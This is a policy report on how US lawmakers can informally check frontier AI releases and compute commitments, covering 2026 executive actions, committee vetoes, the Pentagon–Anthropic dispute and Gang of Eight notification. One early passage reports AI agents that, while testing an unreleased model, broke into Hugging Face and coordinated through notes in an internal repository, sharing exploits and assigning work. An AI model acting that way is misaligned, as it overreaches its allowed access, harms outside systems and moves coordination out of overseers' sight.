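# Informal legislative checks on frontier AI releases and compute commitments

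## Who decides on frontier AI releases, and what lawmakers can do informally

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability at the time. In the United States, a few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, build these models and decide when to release them and to whom. The executive branch began to intervene in those decisions during 2026. Congress has not legislated on them, and no federal statute requires a company to tell Congress about a new model before releasing it. These companies also depend on compute commitments, which are large, hard-to-reverse undertakings to supply, finance, host or export computing power for AI.

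Legislators who want to influence either kind of decision therefore rely mostly on informal checks, which are constraints a legislator can apply without a law, a vote of the chamber or a court order. For example, a committee chair may object to a plan in private, or a senator may publish something that a company would rather keep quiet. How much legislators can do this way depends on who makes the decision, at what point, and whether the law compels anyone.

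### The stages of a release

A new model usually goes through internal use at the company that built it, then limited access, then general availability. A release decision is a choice to deploy, limit, delay or withhold the model at any of these stages.

During internal use, only the developer's own staff and systems run the model. The company alone makes decisions about it, and outsiders may not know that it exists. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, notes that many earlier proposals for governing AI overlooked this stage. Yet harm can start here. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share code, and the company's researchers traced the incident back to early May. According to Nolan, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) were then evaluating an unreleased model, got stuck on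 their security tasks and began to leave notes for one another in an internal software repository. The notes grew into a kind of message board where agents shared partial exploits and assigned work.

Under limited access, a company makes a model available only to selected outsiders. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview, a model that could find severe flaws in widely used software. It gave the model to selected organisations under a programme called Project Glasswing and kept it from the public for fear of misuse, according to The Indian Express's *Why US has barred foreigners from accessing Anthropic’s Mythos and Fable*. The developer used to choose these early users alone, but since June 2026 federal officials have also been involved in the choice.

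General availability means that any customer can use the model, but seldom with its full capabilities. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, it added filters that send risky requests about cybersecurity or biology to a less capable model. The company therefore also decides how much of a model's ability the public gets, and outsiders can object to the safeguards without contesting the launch date.

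A company can switch off a released model within hours if the model runs only on its own servers. Once it publishes the weights, the numerical parameters that let others run a copy, it cannot recall those copies. An objection to releasing an open-weight model therefore has little effect unless it comes before the release.

### What the executive can do

The most forceful intervention so far came on 12 June 2026, when Anthropic received a directive under export control powers, which the government normally uses to restrict the sale of physical goods such as advanced chips. The directive barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the company's most advanced models, whether they were inside or outside the country and even if they worked for Anthropic. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos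 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised other developers to consider whether they need controls that establish a user's nationality, which suggests that Anthropic cut off all customers because it could not reliably identify the foreign nationals among them.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said the government's letter gave no specifics about the security concern. The company understood that officials had heard of a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. It replied that the technique had revealed only minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic nevertheless treated the directive as legally binding and complied. According to De Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026), the models stayed off for nineteen days while officials and the company worked on stronger security.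 Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a transparent process set out in statute and said the directive did not meet that standard.

On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that it would first offer its next models, GPT-5.6, only to a limited number of trusted users whom the federal government had vetted. According to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), the company did so under pressure from the administration. The wider launch followed on 9 July. De Mooy saw no legal basis for the government's role in these weeks, only pressure, and supposed that the companies expected resisting to be worse for them than complying. In remarks carried by PYMNTS, Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, complained of an "almost vibes-based system" for deciding what gets approval.

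On 2 June President Trump had already signed an order setting up a more regular procedure, Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Under the order, officials build a classified test of a model's ability to carry out cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's signals intelligence service, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may ask whether its model qualifies, may give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and may choose early users together with officials. The order places the 30 days before the developer shares the model with "other trusted partners", and so before the limited-access stage, though press accounts mostly describe them as the 30 days before public release. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive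 order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reported that Trump had abandoned an earlier draft that set the period at 90 days.

The administration finished the detailed framework by its deadline at the start of August but declined to publish it. A White House official told Axios that unclassified material need not go to everyone (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Outsiders know the terms only through people close to the talks. Nolan's sources said that the framework applies to closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks, without clearly defining either phrase, and that it appears to leave out open-weight models. Officials reportedly want to review a version close to launch in a high-security environment and to limit its use by the company's own employees during the review. If the report about employees is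 right, the framework also covers internal use, which few earlier schemes did. The framework was still not public on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what remained unknown. Lawmakers have asked to see it.

The August review is formally voluntary. The order states that it authorises no mandatory licensing or preclearance, and a legal analysis in Just Security argues that the president could not have created such a requirement without a statute and that courts would quickly stop an attempt. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, nonetheless describes the framework as voluntary "in name only". Both positions are defensible, because the disclaimer covers only the order's section on frontier models, and a later section preserves every power that agencies already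 have by law. Ten days after the signing, export controls took two models off the market, as any company considering declining the review knows.

The review can also stay secret, because neither the government nor the developer has to release the results or even say that a review took place, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports. The public learned that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model because its chief executive, Sam Altman, mentioned it.

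A small unit in the Commerce Department does much of the technical work. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, under an order by President Biden. In June 2025 it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with the job of testing models for cyber, biological and chemical risks under voluntary agreements with developers, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand*. It has since been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, and has no permanent head. The centre used to publish its assessments, so any legislator could read them. In June 2026 administration officials told it to stop publishing them while they carried out the new order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns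 Grow*.

Control has since moved closer to the president. In October CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three senior officials of the centre would answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. On 8 November the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* cited two former officials who said that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics in that article feared that political appointees or deference to industry might alter or mute the findings, while others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and prominence. The testing still depends on the developers' consent.

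The most public and loosest of these arrangements is the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which the president and the heads of leading technology companies signed on 29 September. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), it makes each company responsible for developing its own technology safely, lists steps towards that end, and allows that it may later make sense to turn those steps into law. For now it is only an agreement, and the administration has not explained how it will monitor the signatories.

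Congress has no fixed role in these decisions. Executive Order 14409 assigns tasks on frontier models to more than half a dozen senior officials, but none to a legislator. House Speaker Mike Johnson attended the lunch on 29 September and praised the companies' principles afterwards, but he went as the president's guest and ally.

### What Congress can do, and who in Congress can do it

Congress has four relevant formal powers under the Constitution and its own rules. It can pass a statute, which needs both chambers and the president's signature, or two-thirds of each chamber to override a veto. It controls federal spending through annual appropriations, so it could double or eliminate the testing centre's budget. Its committees can subpoena companies as well as officials, legally ordering them to testify or hand over documents. The Senate also confirms cabinet secretaries and many other senior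 appointees, including the national cyber director.

Legislators can use each of these powers informally by hinting at it long before they invoke it. In a closed consultation, decision-makers tell selected legislators about a plan and may hear their objections, partly because those legislators will later vote on budgets and nominees. A letter with questions carries more weight when its author could follow it with a subpoena. For exports, a hold is an objection by a committee leader that the executive, by custom rather than law, waits to see resolved. Publication needs the least formal backing, since any member can tell the press what he or she may lawfully disclose.

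Some lawmakers have far more of these means than others. In the table below, a ranking member is the senior member of the minority party on a committee. The Gang of Eight consists of the four party leaders of the House and Senate and the chairs and ranking members of the two intelligence committees.

| Position | Formal powers | Informal means |
|---|---|---|
| Party leader | The Speaker and the Senate majority leader largely decide what reaches a vote; minority leaders do not | A seat in the Gang of Eight; direct access to the president and to company heads |
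| Committee chair | Calls hearings and sets the committee's agenda; most House chairs can issue a subpoena alone, while Senate chairs usually need a vote or the ranking member's consent | Private objections, holds on some exports, letters with a possible subpoena behind them |
| Ranking member | No subpoena alone; a vote and a share of the committee's staff | Often the same briefings as the chair, holds on some exports, letters that officials can more safely ignore |
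| Ordinary member | One vote and the right to introduce bills; a single senator can also refuse unanimous consent | Letters, speeches, the press, alliances with better-placed colleagues |

On 14 September, Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, demanded a classified briefing for all senators on the testing of frontier models, chips and cyberattacks. As minority leader, he controlled neither the Senate's agenda nor any committee that might have enforced the demand. The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act* describes another difficulty, which committee chairs also face. AI touches national security, jobs, energy and consumer protection, so responsibility for it is spread across committees that rarely act together. A developer or an official can therefore argue that a chair who objects lacks jurisdiction.

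A single senator can easily keep the Senate from acting, but no rule lets one senator keep a company from releasing a model. On the day of the White House lunch, Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, asked the Senate to pass an AI safety bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that works only if nobody objects. Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, blocked the request by objecting.

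### What changes in January 2027

Democrats won both chambers of Congress from the Republicans in the midterm elections of 3 November 2026. NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026) lists seven Senate seats that changed hands, in North Carolina, South Carolina, Ohio, Texas, Kansas, Iowa and Maine. On 4 November, The Indian Express' *US midterm election results 2026* (2026) reported 54 Senate seats for Democrats and allied independents and 44 for Republicans, with two races undecided. Democrats led in the House by 228 to 139, with 68 races undecided.

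The new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, is likely to replace Johnson as Speaker, and Robert Garcia of California expects to chair the House Oversight Committee, which investigates the executive. A Democrat will replace John Thune as Senate majority leader. Democrats will also chair every committee, including Senate Commerce, now led by Cruz, and House Foreign Affairs, which deals with chip exports and is now led by Brian Mast. Republicans will become the ranking members. The Gang of Eight will still have four members from each party, but the parties will swap majority and minority roles.

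The Democrats thus gain control of subpoenas, hearings and Senate confirmations, and can use them without Republican votes. Passing laws will be harder, because Trump has promised to become "Mr. Veto". Even with both open seats, the Democrats would have 56 senators, short of the 60 needed to end debate on most bills and the 67 needed to override a veto. They also need a deal with Republicans on appropriations. So for the next two years, pressure on a release is more likely to come through letters, hearings and private objections than through a statute.

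It is less clear what the new chairs will press for, because both parties are divided over AI. Bernie Sanders, who sits with the Senate Democrats, wants to pause the development of advanced systems, while other Democrats would settle for tougher reviews or mandatory reporting of catastrophic risks. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, supports mandatory testing before deployment, contrary to Johnson and Trump's position. A Democratic chair who objects to a release may have support from some Republicans, while some Democrats may prefer to let it go ahead.

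The present leaders and chairs keep their posts until 3 January. They are still negotiating the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence policy bill. The Senate's version already contains three measures on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*.

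## Why an informal objection can bind

A committee chair who objects in private to a model release or a chip sale cannot order anyone to stop. Much of what legislators do without passing a law is not legally binding. Garvey and Sheffner (2021), attorneys at the Congressional Research Service, which advises members of Congress, give the example of a House resolution of inquiry, a formal request for information from the executive. Such a resolution cannot bind an agency and works only as far as it persuades, and a private objection has no firmer basis in law.

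Officials have given way to committee objections for decades, mainly because defying a committee can leave them worse off than complying. The best record of this comes from the years after the Supreme Court ended Congress's power to veto executive decisions outright.

### How committee vetoes outlived the Supreme Court

For half a century Congress wrote legislative vetoes into statutes. These clauses let one chamber, both chambers or a single committee cancel an executive decision without passing a new law. *The Legislative Veto* (Fisher, 1993) traces the idea to presidents rather than to Congress. Herbert Hoover wanted to reorganise federal departments without taking each change through the normal legislative process. In 1932 Congress let him do so by executive order, on condition that either chamber could reject an order within sixty days. Hoover benefited because opponents could not amend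 his orders or stall them in committee, and Congress benefited because it could delegate power and still block how he used it.

These vetoes were always legally doubtful, but officials often respected them anyway. In 1978 President Jimmy Carter declared them all unconstitutional and said he would treat them only as a requirement to report to Congress and wait. The same day, reporters asked his attorney general, Griffin Bell, what would happen if Congress voted against a pending arms sale to the Middle East. Bell said the president would not have to follow the vote but could still do so out of comity, the courtesy one branch of government shows another.

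The Supreme Court settled the legal question in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Jagdish Rai Chadha had come to the United States as a student and stayed after his visa expired. An immigration judge suspended his deportation, but the House of Representatives vetoed the suspensions for him and five others on a list of 340 people. Chief Justice Warren Burger's majority opinion held that Congress is legislating whenever it changes the rights or duties of people outside Congress, so it must pass the measure through both chambers and send it to the president to sign or veto. Justice Byron White, who dissented, counted nearly 200 other statutory provisions that the ruling invalidated along with the one used against Chadha.

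Congress nevertheless kept writing committee vetoes into bills, and presidents kept signing them. Fisher put the number of new ones at more than 200 by October 1992. A survey cited in the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Mechanisms for Agency Oversight After INS v. Chadha* (2026) found nearly 1,000 by the end of 2013, though it covered enacted clauses, not how often committees refused something.

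When presidents sign such a bill, they often declare that they will treat the committee's approval as having no legal force. Agencies tend to seek the approval anyway. Fisher argues that this is because a president can withstand a constitutional quarrel with a committee, while an agency has to return to the same committee every year for money and authority. The Pentagon wrote the practice into its own rules. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Vetoes After Chadha* (2005), officials who wanted to shift money between programmes sent a standard form to the committees concerned, waited for a letter from each, and then moved only the lowest amount any of them had approved.

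Courts have accepted this kind of deference as long as it stays voluntary. A committee may press an official to give way, but Congress cannot require the official to obey the committee. In 1984 a federal appeals court found nothing unconstitutional in an agency choosing to respect committee objections to sales of surplus government property. But when Congress set up a board of its own members with the power to veto plans for Washington's two main airports, the Supreme Court ruled against the board, even though the statute described the members as serving only as individuals.

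### NASA's promise of 1984

A dispute at NASA shows how a committee can keep control without a legal right to it. For about four years, Congress had set legal caps on NASA's spending on particular programmes. NASA could exceed a cap with permission from the Appropriations Committees, which draft the annual spending bills.

On 18 July 1984 President Reagan signed the spending bill that covered NASA and objected to seven provisions that required committee approval. He said he would carry out the law in line with *Chadha*, which implied that agencies would tell the committees their plans and then act without needing their approval. The House Appropriations Committee answered that it would repeal the committee veto and, with it, NASA's authority to exceed the spending ceilings on its programmes. NASA would then have needed a new act of Congress every time a technical problem pushed a programme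 over its ceiling.

NASA's administrator, James Beggs, wrote to the committees on 9 August and suggested taking both the ceilings and the committee veto out of the statute. The committees would instead list the ceilings in the conference report, which explains how Congress expects agencies to carry out a law but is not itself law. In return, he promised that NASA would not spend above any ceiling without the committees' prior approval. NASA was still keeping that promise when Fisher wrote about it nine years later. The letter was not legally binding, but the committees could put the ceilings back into the next year's bill.

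The threat was believable because the committee could easily carry it out, by applying the Court's ruling literally and leaving NASA to deal with the result. A dispute over foreign aid soon showed that Congress was willing to go that far. In 1987 James Miller, the White House budget director, objected to a clause that required the Appropriations Committees' written approval before the administration moved aid money from one account to another. The House committee threatened to delete the clause along with the power to move money at all, and Miller's office backed down. When he objected again in 1988, Congress carried out the threat. In 1989 the two sides settled on a law that required the administration only to follow the usual notification procedures, which gave the committees fifteen days to object. The administration could legally ignore an objection, but Fisher judged that if it did,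 it would most likely lose the power to move money the following year.

The executive sometimes offers legislators a veto to get something it wants. In 1989 Secretary of State James Baker needed $50 million in humanitarian aid for the Contras, the rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. He promised Congress that the Contras would receive nothing after 30 November unless party leaders and the relevant committees sent him letters of approval. Four members of Congress sued over this side agreement, and a court dismissed the case.

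All of these disputes concern spending, where committees are strongest, and Fisher chose them to show that committee control had survived. He does not count the objections that agencies ignored, so we can use his cases to explain how an informal promise can hold for years, but not to estimate how often an objection works.

### A simple model of yielding

Some invented numbers make the logic easier to follow. The model below is an illustration, not an estimate of any real decision, and it has four terms:

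- B is what the decision-maker gains by going ahead on schedule.
- L is the penalty that a lawmaker could impose.
- p is the chance that a lawmaker who knows of the plan imposes the penalty.
- q is the chance that the lawmaker learns of the plan in time.

Once a lawmaker has objected, the lawmaker clearly knows about the plan, so the decision-maker yields if pL > B. Before telling anyone about the plan, the decision-maker drops it only if qpL > B.

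Suppose B is $100 million, L is $1 billion, p is 0.2 and q is 0.3. Once a lawmaker has objected, the expected penalty is 0.2 × $1 billion, or $200 million. That is more than the $100 million gain, so the decision-maker yields. If nobody outside has heard of the plan, the expected penalty is 0.3 × $200 million, or $60 million, and the decision-maker does better by saying nothing and going ahead. If p falls to 0.05, the expected penalty after an objection drops to $50 million, and the decision-maker can ignore the lawmaker openly.

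With these values of B and L, an objection works only if p is above 0.1. At a p of 0.2, the decision-maker would give up an undisclosed plan only if q were above 0.5. A lawmaker who could stop a plan may therefore never hear about it, because the people who could disclose it know they would have to give it up if the lawmaker objected.

The size of the request also matters. A chair who asks for a two-week delay, or for a smaller group of early users, puts only part of B at risk. If the delay costs $20 million, a $1 billion penalty with a p of 0.05 is enough, because its expected cost is $50 million. L and p are also related. Committees hesitate to use their heaviest penalties, which often hurt programmes that their own members want, so a smaller but more credible penalty may deter more. A $200 million penalty with a p of 0.8 has an expected cost of $160 million, more than three times that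 of the $1 billion penalty.

The four terms depend on different things for an agency and for an AI company.

| Term | For an agency | For an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| B, the gain | Progress on its programme; the president's approval | Revenue; a lead over rivals that may launch first; investors' confidence |
| L, the penalty | Less money or freedom to move it; new reporting duties; stalled nominations | Subpoenas and hearings; bad publicity; lost federal contracts; a stricter law later |
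| p, the chance of the penalty | Whether the committee writes a bill that has to pass, and whether it has carried out threats before | Whether the lawmaker chairs a committee with jurisdiction, and whether colleagues and the president would go along |
| q, the chance of learning in time | Required reports; officials who talk; complaints from people affected | Employees who talk; outside testers and customers; the company's own announcements |

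Congress can penalise an agency in small ways as well as large ones. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) found that the Senate's version of the annual defence bill adds many reporting requirements and limits some Pentagon officials' travel until they meet set objectives. Such penalties are easy for a committee to impose, which raises p.

AI companies do not depend on Congress for an annual budget, so a chair cannot threaten them with anything like NASA's spending ceilings. The heaviest penalty, a statute, would face President Trump's promised veto, so p is small as long as he and the company agree. A House chair's threat of a subpoena is more credible because it does not depend on the White House, but a subpoena only takes up management time and perhaps causes some embarrassment, which is far less harmful to a company than losing a product.

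The executive can do much more than a committee, which could not have imposed June's export controls on Anthropic. A legislator who wants to influence a company may get further by persuading an official who has such powers. In export cases, committee holds give legislators a more direct route.

### What studies of Congress have found

In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), which addresses q in the model, Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz asked why members of Congress seem to spend so little time checking on agencies. They distinguished two kinds of oversight. In police-patrol oversight, a committee examines an agency's work on its own initiative, looking for problems. In fire-alarm oversight, Congress gives citizens and interest groups ways to find out what an agency is doing and to complain, and it steps in when they do. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that members sensibly prefer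 alarms. Patrols use up time on agencies that are doing nothing wrong and still miss much of what is going wrong, while people who complain do most of the work of finding the problem and are grateful for help. The article is a theoretical argument that draws on earlier research. It includes no statistical test, so it doesn't measure how often a complaint changes a decision.

Fire-alarm oversight, in which legislators rely on outside complaints, needs outsiders who can notice a problem. A new drug or a pollution rule affects people who will write to their representatives. When a model is in internal use, there is no such group to complain, as in the weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. Employees could complain, but they may lose their jobs for it.

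In *Legislative Capacity and Executive Unilateralism*, Alexander Bolton and Sharece Thrower (2016) used about a century of executive orders, the directives by which presidents make policy without a new law, to study whether and when Congress restrains presidents. They compared how many orders presidents issued when the other party controlled Congress with how many they issued otherwise, and examined whether the difference depended on the resources Congress had at the time, such as staff. Before the mid-1940s, when Congress had few staff, presidents issued more orders when the other party controlled Congress, as though they were going around it. After Congress had built up its staff and expertise, presidents issued fewer orders when the other party controlled it.

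The finding suggests that opposition alone does not restrain a president, who must also expect Congress to be able to notice an order, understand it and respond. In the model, capacity raises both p and q. However, the presidency and the federal government also changed greatly in the 1940s, so Congress's new staff may not explain the whole shift. A president may also replace orders with less visible instruments, such as the phone calls and unpublished frameworks that have shaped AI releases this year, and a count of orders would then wrongly suggest restraint. Bolton and Thrower also studied the effect of a whole Congress on a president, which is very different from one chair's effect on a company. Still, with an opposing party taking over both chambers in January, the finding is a reason to ask how many people on the relevant committees can judge a safety test.

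### The Pentagon and Anthropic in February 2026

Senior senators tried this kind of private objection in early 2026. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, but talks over wider military use of its Claude models broke down that September, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. The company refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which choose their final targets without a human decision. The Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose but would not accept the company's limits.

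On Tuesday 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, until 5:01 p.m. that Friday to let the military use Claude as it saw fit. According to Axios' *Congress rips Pentagon over "sophomoric" Anthropic fight* (2026), Hegseth threatened to declare the company a "supply chain risk", which would stop defence contractors from using its products in their Pentagon work. The government had traditionally reserved that label for companies tied to foreign adversaries. The Pentagon could also have invoked the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to adapt its model to military needs.

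Before the deadline, top members of the Senate Armed Services Committee wrote privately to both sides, urging Hegseth and Amodei to extend their talks and work with Congress on a solution. ABC News obtained the letter, and Axios's *Scoop* (2026) also reported the intervention. The senators noted that the Pentagon said it did not intend to conduct mass surveillance or use autonomous weapons without human oversight, and called these "positions that we in Congress endorse". They thought the meaning of "lawful use" needed more work, perhaps including new legislation. Other senators objected publicly in a letter, released by Senator Markey's office, that called the threats an alarming abuse of government power.

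The private letter did not get the extension. Hegseth ordered the supply-chain label that same Friday. In the *Ranking Member Coons statement on Pentagon–Anthropic dispute* (2026), Chris Coons of Delaware, the senior Democrat on the Senate subcommittee that funds the Pentagon, urged the department to reverse course at once. The department did not, and the label took effect in March.

Lack of information cannot explain the failure. The press reported the ultimatum days before it expired, so q was close to 1. The senators also had large penalties available, since their committee writes the defence bill. But Hegseth had some reason to doubt they would use them. Roger Wicker, the committee's Republican chair, had told reporters the day before that he expected the dispute to be resolved, and that the Pentagon had other suppliers if Anthropic refused. In the passages ABC News published, the senators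 asked for more time and specified no penalty for refusal. The House Appropriations Committee had specified a penalty in 1984, and NASA knew the committee could impose it.

Factors other than a low p may also explain the outcome. The letter came just before the deadline, when backing down would have been conspicuous. Hegseth may also have valued the example the label would set for other contractors, which would make B large. He had the president's support, and his position differed from that of Beggs, whose agency needed the committees' goodwill to manage its projects. The outcome fits Fisher's distinction between agencies, which have to get along with their committees, and presidents and their close advisers, who can risk a confrontation.

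Anthropic turned to the courts, with mixed results. In the summer a federal judge in California found that the Pentagon had acted illegally by punishing the company for its criticism. On 25 September, in a separate case about a different rule, an appeals court in Washington upheld the supply chain risk label by two votes to one. *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reports that the majority had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions but held that the label depends on what Anthropic does, not on why. The Pentagon may therefore keep removing Claude from its systems, but the rest of the government can still use it. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and the administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse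 (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably grant the request, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Congress has moved more slowly. On 25 March Senator Mark Warner and five other senators wrote to six AI companies to ask on what terms the Pentagon could use their systems (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Warner Leads Colleagues in Pressing for Answers on AI Companies’ Engagements*, 2026). By July a Senate panel had approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). As of mid-October the full House had passed the annual defence bill, but the Senate had only approved it in committee (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National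 Defense Authorization*, 2026). If Congress uses that bill to limit how the military uses AI, the limits will come at least nine months after Hegseth's deadline.

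## Secret notification of a few congressional leaders

Since 1980, US law has let the president tell only eight members of Congress about the most sensitive covert actions, instead of both full intelligence committees. If the president follows the procedure, those eight are almost certain to learn of a plan in time. But the secrecy that gets them the information also makes it harder for them to act on it, because nearly every penalty Congress can impose needs other members' votes, and the eight usually cannot tell those members what the penalty would be for.

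### What the law requires

A covert action is something the government does to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad while hiding its role. The definition excludes ordinary intelligence gathering, diplomacy, military activity and law enforcement. It includes cyber operations used to influence conditions abroad in this way, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2018). A company that releases an AI model is not carrying out a covert action, and neither are officials who test the model beforehand. An agency that used the same model in a hidden cyberattack on a foreign government would probably have to report the attack.

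Before a covert action starts, the president must approve a "finding", which determines that the action supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. The U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* requires the finding to be in writing, although in an emergency officials have up to 48 hours to write it up. The finding must name every agency that takes a significant part and specify whether outsiders will also do so. It cannot approve something that has already happened or authorise a breach of the Constitution or a statute. Agencies may not spend money on a covert action without a finding.

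The president then reports the finding to Congress in one of three ways.

| Type of notice | When the president may use it | Who hears, and when | What the president owes afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full committees | The normal case | Both intelligence committees, in writing, before the action starts | Written notice of significant changes |
| Gang of Eight | When limiting access is essential "to meet extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests" | The eight, and any other congressional leaders the president adds, before the action starts | Written reasons for the limit; within 180 days, access for both committees or new reasons to the eight |
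| No prior notice | The statute sets no test; presidents claim the power under the Constitution | Both intelligence committees, "in a timely fashion" | Reasons for not giving notice beforehand |

In all three cases the chairs of the two committees receive a signed copy of the finding. When the president tells only the eight, the other committee members must at least learn that a notification took place and get a general description of it. The president can renew the restriction every 180 days, with no statutory limit on renewals.

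Several of these safeguards date from 2010. The House Intelligence Committee had voted to go further and let the committees themselves decide when to restrict a briefing. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications*, the White House objected and warned that the president's advisers would recommend a veto, and the House settled for the Senate's milder changes.

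The statute does not specify whether staff may attend. According to the Congressional Research Service (2019), observers described some past limited briefings as oral and often cursory, with one or two senior staff members joining the chairs and ranking members. Staff directors have also sometimes joined briefings for the "Gang of Four", the heads of the two intelligence committees. Neither the statute nor the committees' rules mention this format. Members have often had to do without staff help. Jane Harman, then the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, complained to President George W. Bush in January 2006 that members in Gang of Eight briefings could not take notes, consult their lawyers or talk to committee colleagues.

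Under a neighbouring section of the U.S. Code, the reporting rules do not require the committees to approve an intelligence activity before it starts. Senator Howard Baker pushed for that clause in 1980 to make clear that Congress was not gaining a veto.

A member who objects can still lawfully act, most simply by telling the president, who may hesitate to go ahead against the wishes of the few legislators who know. The member can also raise the objection with the other leaders in the group, or try to cut off the money. The CIA usually pays for the first stage of a covert action from a contingency reserve, which it can spend without further approval but which Congress has to refill each year. A refusal to refill the reserve would therefore take effect only after the operation had begun, and the eight would first have to persuade committee members who might know almost nothing about the operation.

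Walter Huddleston, who managed the 1980 bill in the Senate, said the eight members would decide when to inform the full committees, under procedures the committees would write. The Congressional Research Service found no such procedures in the committees' rules in 2013. Members who had taken part in the notifications said the practices that did exist came from the executive branch. A member can also disclose the information publicly, but the Constitution protects only what members say as part of their legislative work.

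### Notice as a bargain

Congress created the Gang of Eight procedure after a military mission to rescue American hostages in Iran failed in April 1980. President Carter had not told Congress about the mission beforehand. Most members of the intelligence committees reportedly understood the need for secrecy, but Birch Bayh, who chaired the Senate committee, worried that the administration did not trust the committees. He suggested that future presidents tell a smaller group, "so that at least somebody in the oversight mechanism would know".

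The Senate report on the bill gave another purpose, to "share the President's burden on difficult decisions". This benefits a president because leaders who heard about an operation in advance find it harder to condemn him if it goes wrong.

Presidents have been less willing to bind themselves on timing. In the 1980s the Senate Intelligence Committee and William Casey, the director of central intelligence, signed an informal agreement on reporting called the Casey Accords. In 1986 they added a promise that the committee would receive notice before the first supply of significant military equipment in an ongoing operation. According to the Congressional Research Service (2006), this reportedly happened several months after President Reagan had secretly authorised missile transfers to Iran. Congress learned of the Iran sales from the press that November. The Appropriations Committees could hold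 NASA to its promise by checking its spending, but the Senate committee had no independent way to detect a missile shipment left out of its briefings.

Congress and the president argued about timing again in 1991, when Congress rewrote the law. House and Senate negotiators held that "timely" notice meant within a few days. President George H. W. Bush replied that he expected to meet that standard but might invoke his constitutional powers to wait longer. Robert Gates, his nominee to run the CIA, said he would consider resigning if the president withheld notice for more than a few days. The negotiators conceded that no statute could stop a president from making the constitutional claim.

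### The Manhattan Project

Officials were briefing a handful of leaders in secret long before the law provided for it. The War Department initially funded the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, with money it already had for other purposes. Harry Truman, then a senator, led a committee that looked for waste in defence spending, and in 1943 its inquiries reached one of the project's plants. In June, Secretary of War Henry Stimson telephoned him and asked him to drop the matter. Truman agreed at once, saying he needed to know only that the plant had a specific purpose and that Stimson thought it was all right. He learned what the plant was for in April 1945, after Roosevelt's death made him president.

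By 1944 the project needed more money than the department could quietly move between accounts. Pry (2010), in *The Role of Congress in the Strategic Posture of the United States*, names seven legislators who learned the secret. In the House they were Speaker Sam Rayburn, Majority Leader John McCormack and Minority Leader Joseph Martin. The senators were the two party leaders, Alben Barkley and Wallace White, and the two senior members of the subcommittee on military spending, Elmer Thomas and Styles Bridges.

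General Leslie Groves, who directed the project, later described the House meeting. Stimson went through the spending so far, the future needs and the construction schedule. General George Marshall, the army's chief of staff, explained how the bomb fitted into the war plans, and Vannevar Bush, who oversaw wartime research, explained the science. The three congressmen approved without reservation. They agreed that Rayburn would learn in advance where the request would sit in the spending bill, and that the three congressmen would tell a few members of the Appropriations Committee not to question it.

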